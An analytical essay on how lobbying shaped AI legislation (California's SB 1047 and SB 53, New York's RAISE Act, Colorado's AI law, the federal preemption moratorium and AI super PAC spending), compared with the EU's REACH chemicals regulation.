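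Both provisions were removed before the bill passed. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

A model had to meet both conditions. By the method Jack Clark used for the EU threshold, with chips at $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million. A developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and twice as many if chip prices halved. The EU's fixed threshold has covered more companies as computing has become cheaper. The cost test would have prevented this, but it would also have exempted increasingly powerful models each year.

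Developers of covered models had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties for the resulting model. The original developer was meant to remain responsible for smaller adaptations.

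### The August 2024 amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic wanted him to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to have the bill hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care.

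Legislators amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). They met each of these requests at least in part:

| Issue | Before August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | No division, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care", with the quality of the safety protocol as one factor |
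| Fines for developers' safety violations | Possible before any harm | Only after harm, or where there is an imminent threat to public safety |
| Fine-tuning limit | Based on compute | Also requires a cost above $10 million |

The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a violation before it hurt anyone, and the new board would have had to approve changes to the compute thresholds.

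Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. The August changes are one of the clearest cases in AI legislation of amendments attributed to a particular company, because Wiener, who wrote the bill, named Anthropic. The company then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

The amendments did not win over the other large developers. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that August, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta had raised objections in June, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill throughout. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his company xAI.

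Meta and other open-source developers objected that the bill could make a developer that published a model's weights responsible for a dangerous version somebody else made. The bill partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. Responsibility for other people's modifications was harder to resolve, because removing it completely would have let a developer publish a model whose safeguards anyone could remove for a few hundred dollars.

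The $10 million limit seems to have accidentally created a gap. The final text lists the modified copies for which the original developer is responsible, but the only fine-tuned copies it mentions are those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, it leaves out the cheap modifications that worried people most. Legislators probably meant to cover copies that cost less, and a court might have relied on the developer's general duty to take care instead.

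### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how a model was used and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

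Newsom was right that small models can also be dangerous, but if regulating only large models leaves a gap, the natural remedy is to cover more models, not to reject the bill. His other argument better supports the veto, because strict duties on a large model impose a needless burden if the model turns out to be harmless.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies later described their position on SB 1047 in similar terms, saying the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it equated size with risk. The veto therefore matched their position, but the argument was also common among academics, and nothing on record ties Newsom's wording to a particular lobbyist.

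After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It concluded that compute thresholds work best as an easy first filter to find developers who may need closer scrutiny.

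### How SB 53 changed between July and September

Wiener's second bill required developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but set no minimum level of safety for models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the bill also dropped SB 1047's liability for harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

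| Issue | 8 July 2025 | Committee amendments, mid-July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, with revenue above $100 million | The same, with revenue above $500 million |
| Other developers above 10^26 | Not applicable | No duties | Basic duties |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the thresholds | Attorney general | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
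| Highest fine | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Must be reported | Must be reported | Must be reported only if it results in death or injury |

The change in the last row seriously weakened the bill. Suppose criminals copy the weights of a model that can help plan cyberattacks. The developer would have had to tell the state within 15 days under the July text, but under the enacted law it doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, when a warning is much less useful.

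The remaining requirements are still substantial. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law.

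The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The committee thus attributes the narrowing as a whole to opposition, but it is harder to determine which opponent obtained which change.

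A letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology associations is useful evidence because the July analysis quoted it at length about seven weeks before the final amendments.

| Request, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|
| Base the law on a model's risk, not the developer's size | No. Legislators raised the revenue threshold |
| Restrict the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Yes. The attorney general lost the power completely |
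| Accept the model cards that developers already publish | Yes |
| Exclude risks from information that is already public | Yes |
| Protect contractors as "covered persons", not as employees | Went further. Contractors lost the protection |
| Punish only intentional or reckless false statements | Partly. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Give companies at least 60 days to correct violations | No |

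The associations got much of what they wanted, and the legislature gave them more on contractors than the letter had asked for. As a result, the outside specialists some developers use to test their models may have less protection than the developers' own staff.

*California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that OpenAI, in a letter to Newsom that did not mention SB 53, argued that the state should treat companies as compliant if they already meet federal or European standards. The enacted law partly matches this request. It lets the state accept equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reports, and it does not recognise European ones.

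The official record shows less about other individual companies. In September, the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) listed eight opponents, all of them associations. A company that works through an association can influence a bill without leaving a record of what it wanted. Government Technology, however, names Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents. When a legislator asked Wiener at the hearing why the big companies had not taken a position, he said he could not speak for them.

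### Start-ups or lobbying?

Supporters of the revenue test say it protects start-ups. Wiener told the committee that he did not want to put the same obligations on a start-up as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. The aim is reasonable because publishing and maintaining a safety framework takes staff that a young company may not have.

The original threshold of $100 million has a documented source. When the committee used the figure in its July analysis, it noted that Anthropic had mentioned this threshold in its own proposal for transparency rules, published nine days earlier. The threshold did not exempt Anthropic, whose revenue was well above it by the time the law took effect.

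The increase to $500 million is harder to explain as help for start-ups. A company with revenue of $400 million can afford to hire a few people to write a safety framework, especially if it can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that legislators made the change partly at the tech industry's request, but does not name a company. The largest opponents had little to gain from it directly, since their revenue far exceeded both thresholds. The chamber of commerce had argued against any test based on a developer's size, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

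Another association, Chamber of Progress, criticized SB 53 in a letter for its "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 53 had no such threshold, although SB 1047 and the RAISE Act did, so the letter is poor evidence of who wanted the change.

The revenue test probably exists to protect start-ups, and lobbying probably explains at least part of its increase from $100 million to $500 million. But the increase was one of the less valuable concessions, because hardly any company both trains models of this size and has annual revenue in that range. Ending the audits and lowering the fines, by contrast, benefited every large developer. The September amendments also added basic duties for developers with revenue below $100 million, which had been completely exempt in July.

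The main weakness of a revenue test is that a company can have large resources and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 without selling anything. If such a company trained a frontier model, it could be among the best-funded developers in the world and still count as small. A test based on training costs, as in SB 1047, does not have this problem.

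Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 for relying on size. SB 53 relies on size even more, since it adds the developer's revenue to the compute test. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if his real concern was how much the laws required of developers, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage when it only triggers a report.

### New York's RAISE Act

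New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the act covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. The model itself had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million. The act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. This closed a loophole in the compute test, because distillation can transfer dangerous abilities at a fraction of the original cost.

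The act also kept SB 1047's most demanding rule. A developer could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Some later commentary, including Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, still gives the June definitions, so the two versions are easy to confuse.

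| Issue | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE with the agreed changes | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money threshold for the full duties | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
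| Highest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services |

New York's law is still stricter than California's on most incident reports and repeat violations, and its new office gives the state permanent staff to read developers' submissions. But the changes cut the fines by 90 percent and removed the only rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

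The ban would have been hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable. The developer would have made the first judgement itself, with a strong interest in finding the risk acceptable. Even so, a ban gives a company's safety staff a legal argument when managers want to release a model early. A duty to publish a framework gives staff that argument only if the framework already forbids the release.

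There is some evidence of lobbying against the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* contains a letter calling the bill's annual audits a barrier to entry for new developers. The audits were in an earlier version and appear to have been dropped from the text that passed in June. Gounardes's press release on the day of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), said the act had succeeded despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

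That is a sponsor's description of his opponents, and it does not connect the money to any particular change. Hochul also had other reasons to prefer California's version. Companies can comply with two similar laws more cheaply than with two different ones, and the federal government was threatening to override state AI laws. Without records of what lobbyists asked her office to change, the evidence shows at most that the amendments matched what the industry wanted.

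Industry may also have influenced New York's law indirectly. The $500 million revenue threshold came out of negotiations over California's September amendments, which also cut California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. When New York followed California's model, companies got much of the benefit of those concessions there without having to win each one again.

### One company under each law

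Suppose a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue raises money from investors and spends $120 million on computing power to train a model with 1.7 × 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties, including audits and the ability to shut the model down, on a developer that spent $120 million training a model, regardless of its revenue. If the developer broke the rules and the model caused harm, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the training cost, or $12 million. For a developer with about $50 million in revenue, that is almost a quarter of revenue. The June version of RAISE would also have applied in full, with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation.

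Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework or a published risk assessment. The agreed version of RAISE follows California's approach, so the company's obligations in New York should be similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

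Even the basic duties are weakly enforced. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would face no fine under the act for hiding an incident. The attorney general might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

If cheaper chips had cut the cost of the same training run to $90 million, neither SB 1047 nor the June version of RAISE would have covered it, but SB 53 would still apply. If a corporation with $600 million in revenue bought the start-up, SB 53 would treat the start-up as large from the following year, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

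### Did large developers want rules that burden rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture to the detriment of start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before, three days after amendments narrowed it.

The accusation that the bills protect large developers from competition does not fit the law very well. SB 53 exempts small developers from nearly all of its duties, and Anthropic had itself proposed a threshold that would exempt them. Most other large developers fought the bills, which would be odd if the bills protected them.

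A narrower version of the argument, that SB 53 could give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers, is more plausible. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning developers' voluntary safety commitments into law to create "a level playing field". A company that already publishes a detailed safety framework has little to lose from such a law, while a competitor that does less has to catch up. Making competitors catch up would help Anthropic commercially and also serve the law's purpose, and Anthropic may have supported the bill for both reasons.

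Anthropic also had reservations about the compute threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote its view that 10^26 is "an acceptable starting point" that may miss some powerful models. They add their own concern that developers might stop training just below the threshold to avoid the law. SB 53 makes this somewhat harder by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

### From January 2026

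SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The following month the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. But only the attorney general can seek a fine, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade the state to act.

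A developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising less in the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework must address ten subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. If a company weakens its framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, so public criticism is the main deterrent.

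California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the thresholds by 1 January 2027, the month New York's law takes effect. It must consult industry, academics and open-source developers, among others. The July version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but now the legislature must pass a new law to change it. This protects the thresholds from the kind of quiet increase that companies and governments have sought in Brussels. It also gives opponents of a lower threshold another full legislative process in which to stop it if smaller models become dangerous.

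## Colorado's AI law and the federal effort to override state laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, resembled the EU's high-risk rules more than the frontier AI laws of California and New York. It had no compute threshold and applied to AI used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before any of its requirements took effect. Meanwhile, much of the industry was asking Congress for a federal law that would override state AI laws generally.

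### The 2024 law and its exemptions

The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Both developers and deployers (organisations that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to give deployers documentation. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people that AI was involved. They also had to give rejected applicants an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal.

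A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees was exempt from the programme and the yearly assessment if it used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on its own data. A dental practice with 30 employees could therefore buy applicant-ranking software without assessing it, but it still had to take reasonable care and explain rejections.

The exemptions for regulated industries came with conditions:

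- Insurers counted as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms.
- Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if regulators examined them under AI guidance at least as strict as the act.
- Health care providers covered by federal privacy law were exempt for AI recommendations that a clinician had to act on, unless the system was high-risk.

It is unclear which of these exemptions legislators added at an industry's request. All three industries had reason to ask, but legislators may instead have exempted them because they were already regulated. That is especially plausible for insurers, which were already subject to a Colorado law on the same problem. The bank exemption covered only banks whose regulators had issued suitable guidance.

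### From postponement to replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations". He warned that it was complex to comply with and could add to a patchwork of state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Attempts to amend it in the regular 2025 session failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that wanted strong rules. In August 2025, legislators delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported.

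Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Seventeen days later, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189.

| Issue | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions |
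| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty |
| Impact assessments | Every year, for most deployers | None |
| Transparency and records | Required | Required |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The replacement clearly weakens the 2024 law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, although the attorney general can still seek up to $20,000 per violation. Large deployers thus got much of the relief that the 2024 law had reserved for small ones. Consumers kept more than the table might suggest, because companies must still meet transparency and consumer-rights requirements, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as "enhanced".

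Ropes & Gray attributes the new text to a work group that Polis convened, while Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes it to a bipartisan legislative committee. These may be the same body. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the original law, also sponsored its replacement.

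Polis recorded his objections the day he signed the 2024 law, so he did not need the lawsuit to persuade him. Businesses also criticised the law, and the replacement matches much of what they wanted. Because the governor, the companies and the federal government all wanted the law changed, it is hard to say how much any of them contributed. The lawsuit probably strengthened the case for a quick rewrite, because the alternative was to defend the old law against both xAI and the Justice Department.

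### No duties until 2027

As of December 2026, neither version of Colorado's AI law imposes any duties. The old law never took effect, and the new one starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. Companies that use AI to reject job applicants in Colorado must still obey general laws against discrimination, but two and a half years after Polis signed the first AI law, neither version has required them to explain a rejection.

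The lobbying has moved to the detailed rules, which the attorney general's department published as an interim draft on 6 October. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. The department kept the January date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied, reasonably, that such a statement is not binding.

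It also wanted the department to narrow the rule on when a tool is presumed to materially influence a decision, which could affect many companies. For example, a landlord might use software to score prospective tenants and also read their references. The landlord has duties under the act if the score counts as a material influence, but may have none if it is only one minor factor.

The Chamber acknowledged that comments had changed the text, saying the draft already contained revisions "responsive to the September 4 comment cycle". Other groups could also comment, and EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules in October.

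### How the moratorium failed

Companies and their allies spent two years getting Colorado's AI law rewritten. Congress could remove the duties that many states' laws impose through preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Depending on its wording, a single clause could override Colorado's law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Large technology companies and investors supported the moratorium, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, partly because the special procedure for budget bills excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the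 bill.

The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was. Republicans were passing the budget bill without Democratic votes, so they could lose only a few of their own senators and still pass it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a five-year version of the provision with exceptions, then withdrew her support and joined Democrats in moving to delete the provision. Once it was certain to fail, its supporters also voted to delete it, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz.

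The moratorium failed mainly because it threatened too many people at once. The harm would have fallen largely on organised groups that each stood to lose a law, whereas in Stigler's theory it is spread thinly over the public. Republican governors and state attorneys general were defending their own powers, child-safety campaigners wanted to keep rules on chatbots and deepfakes, and Tennessee's musicians had a 2024 law against AI imitations of their voices. The link to broadband money gave states another reason to object. Supporters had little to offer in return because the bill contained no federal safety standard.

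An exemption for one product, like the EU's for machinery, draws far fewer opponents than a federal override of state AI laws, which may be why companies have done better with narrow requests.

### The executive order and the bills of 2026

The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the moratorium's backers soon signalled plans for a new version. Congress did not pass one that year, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding.

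An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law harder to keep, as the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's case shows. Colorado weakened its law even though Congress had not preempted it.

Two proposals in 2026 offered more in return for preemption than the moratorium had. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

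A Senate draft reported in September went much further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal appears to have become law by December.

### One national rule, or none

The case for a single national rule is strong in principle. A company that sells hiring software across the country may have to follow different state definitions of the same decision, and the legal costs burden small firms most. Developers also cannot easily train a separate model for each state. The strictest large state can therefore end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there.

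Few states have passed laws on frontier models, and California's and New York's are now similar, so developers of these models face far fewer than "50 different rulebooks." Differences between state laws are a more serious problem for ordinary business software, which Colorado regulates.

But the moratorium proposed in Congress would not have brought the benefits of a national rule, because it would have suspended state duties without creating federal ones to replace them. General laws on fraud and discrimination might have survived, but they do not require developers to report dangerous incidents to the government. States can also correct their mistakes fairly quickly. Colorado rewrote its law within two years, whereas a ten-year ban passed in 2025 would have lasted until 2035.

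The order of events also matters because companies have much less reason to accept federal duties once state laws are gone, so a promise to write the federal standard later offers little assurance. The three-year limit in the House draft reduces this problem, since companies would have to return to Congress before it expired. Overriding state laws only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect would be safer. The Senate draft comes closer to that, but regulators' definition of the duty of care would determine whether it leaves a gap.

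### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, wants a single set of national AI rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

In April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on election filings, lists only $80.8 million raised, with $37.6 million spent on 50 races. Part of the difference may be money given to the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to disclose its donors.

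Meta put $45 million into one of its own committees, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws and backed Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $23.3 million spent on 14 races by October.

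Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. Reuters described the first half as money to back candidates, but Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence elections. But a gift for public education can free other donations for campaigns. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Public First Action supplied about $15 million of the $20.7 million that the network's Democratic committee had raised by September. The filings do not show where this money originally came from, because the nonprofit's donors are mostly undisclosed. Amodei and other Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs.

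### What the money achieved

Across all AI super PACs, Sataua cites a total of $79 million spent on 68 House and Senate seats. These were some of the most closely watched races:

| Race | AI network spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
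| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $0.9 million for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $1 million for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

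Although Bores's defeat looks like a success for Leading the Future, it does not show that voters disliked the RAISE Act, which he co-wrote. His supporters outspent the group, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The November results are an even weaker guide to opinion on AI rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Many of the advertisements were about subjects other than AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

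The spending may affect legislators more than voters. A state legislator who hopes to run for Congress now knows that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in opposition, though it can also attract support. Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 law as a state representative, beat Evans in the 8th District. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that a super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation spent nearly $1 million supporting him in the primary.

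## Chemicals: the EU's REACH regulation

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to check whether industry's predictions about them were right. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has a longer record. Companies and governments fought over its thresholds and exemptions from 2001 to 2006, the last registration deadline passed in 2018, and in 2026 the Commission dropped a plan to tighten the law.

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) replaced rules that treated newer and older chemicals differently. According to the European Commission's White Paper setting out the plan, *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), companies had to test substances that came onto the market after September 1981 once volumes reached 10 kg a year. They did not have to test the 100,106 older substances, which made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold. Authorities could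 demand tests on an older substance only after proving that it might pose a serious risk, which they could hardly do without tests.

### How the thresholds work

REACH moved the burden of proof to companies. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties. Without a registration, a company may not make the substance in the EU or import it, as the European Parliament explains in its summary of the law. The usual name for this rule is "no data, no market". The amount of data depends on how much each company makes or imports:

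| Tonnes a year, per company | Data | Chemical safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No registration | No |
| 1 to 10 | Physical and chemical properties, plus basic toxicity tests for new or suspect substances | No |
| 10 to 100 | Basic toxicity tests for all substances, plus further studies | Yes |
| 100 to 1,000 | Adds longer-term studies | Yes |
| 1,000 or more | Adds the most demanding long-term studies | Yes |

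Suppose a company makes 5 tonnes a year of a long-established additive that shows no sign of being dangerous. It must tell the agency what the additive is and how people use it, and supply data such as its melting point and flammability. If there were reason to suspect danger, the company would also have to find out, for example, whether the additive irritates skin or poisons water fleas. It would not need a chemical safety report in either case.

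If production rises to 50 tonnes, the company needs the toxicity data even if nothing suggests the substance is hazardous. It normally also needs a 28-day toxicity study and a screening test for effects on reproduction. It must write a chemical safety report, which assesses the dangers and, if the substance is hazardous, explains how users can control them.

The difference makes good economic sense. In 2001 the Commission estimated that the standard tests it planned for the 10 to 100 tonne band would cost about €85,000 per substance. If the additive sells for €5 a kilo, the tests would cost about four months' revenue at 50 tonnes a year, but more than three years' revenue at 5 tonnes.

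Tonnage is only a rough proxy for risk, much as training compute is for AI models. A few tonnes of a chemical in children's toys may do more harm than thousands of tonnes inside a sealed factory. REACH also counts each company's tonnage separately, so ten companies that each make 9 tonnes of a chemical can put 90 tonnes on the market without any having to write a safety report.

### What legislators cut

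The Commission published a draft law for consultation in May 2003 and its formal proposal on 29 October that year. The proposal reduced several duties in the draft, including those for polymers (the long-chain molecules that make up plastics) and intermediates (chemicals that companies make only to turn into other chemicals).

| Issue | Consultation draft, May 2003 | Proposal, October 2003 | Law, December 2006 |
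|---|---|---|---|
| Data for 1 to 10 tonnes | Required | Fewer tests | Toxicity tests only for new or suspect substances |
| Safety report below 10 tonnes | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Polymers | Included in registration | Exempt from registration | Exempt, but the chemicals they are made from may need registration |
| Intermediates transported under strict control | Fuller requirements | Reduced requirements | Reduced requirements |

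The change to the lowest band affected the most substances. The Commission estimated in 2001 that companies sold about 30,000 older substances in amounts above one tonne, 20,000 of them in the 1 to 10 tonne band. Parliament and the Council cut the requirements for this band again after the Commission's proposal, so companies never had to produce toxicity data for many of these substances.

The Commission retreated less from its original plan, the White Paper, than a comparison with the May 2003 draft suggests. The White Paper had already proposed mostly non-animal laboratory tests for the lowest band and lighter testing for well-contained intermediates. The draft then required every manufacturer, importer and industrial user to assess the safety of its chemicals, which critics said went beyond the White Paper. So part of what industry won in 2003 was the removal of duties the Commission had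 only recently added.

The polymer exemption was supposed to be provisional. The scientific case for treating polymers differently was that many are too large to enter living cells. The Commission said it might end the exemption for some polymers once it had sound criteria for choosing them, but it had not done so by December 2026.

### How European industry won the changes

CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association, supported the White Paper's aims but objected to more bureaucracy, according to its statement *CEFIC supports objectives of the white paper on the EU Chemicals Policy*. The industry's best opportunity to change the details was the consultation on the May 2003 draft, which drew more than 6,000 responses. Companies and their associations sent 42 percent of these, and individuals, many of them worried about animal testing, sent about half.

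The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003) lists the main objections and the changes the Commission made in response. The Commission exempted polymers after EU industry and foreign trade partners called their inclusion excessive. It also cut testing requirements and dropped safety reports for low-volume chemicals after industry, some member states and many trade partners complained about the cost.

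These are attributed outcomes, because the Commission itself tied the changes to the complaints. No comparable public record exists for most changes to the AI Act. The memorandum does not show which company or government had the most influence. Groups outside industry also got changes they wanted. Campaigners and some member states, along with some branches of industry, had asked for a stronger push to replace dangerous chemicals, and the Commission added incentives for companies to present substitution plans.

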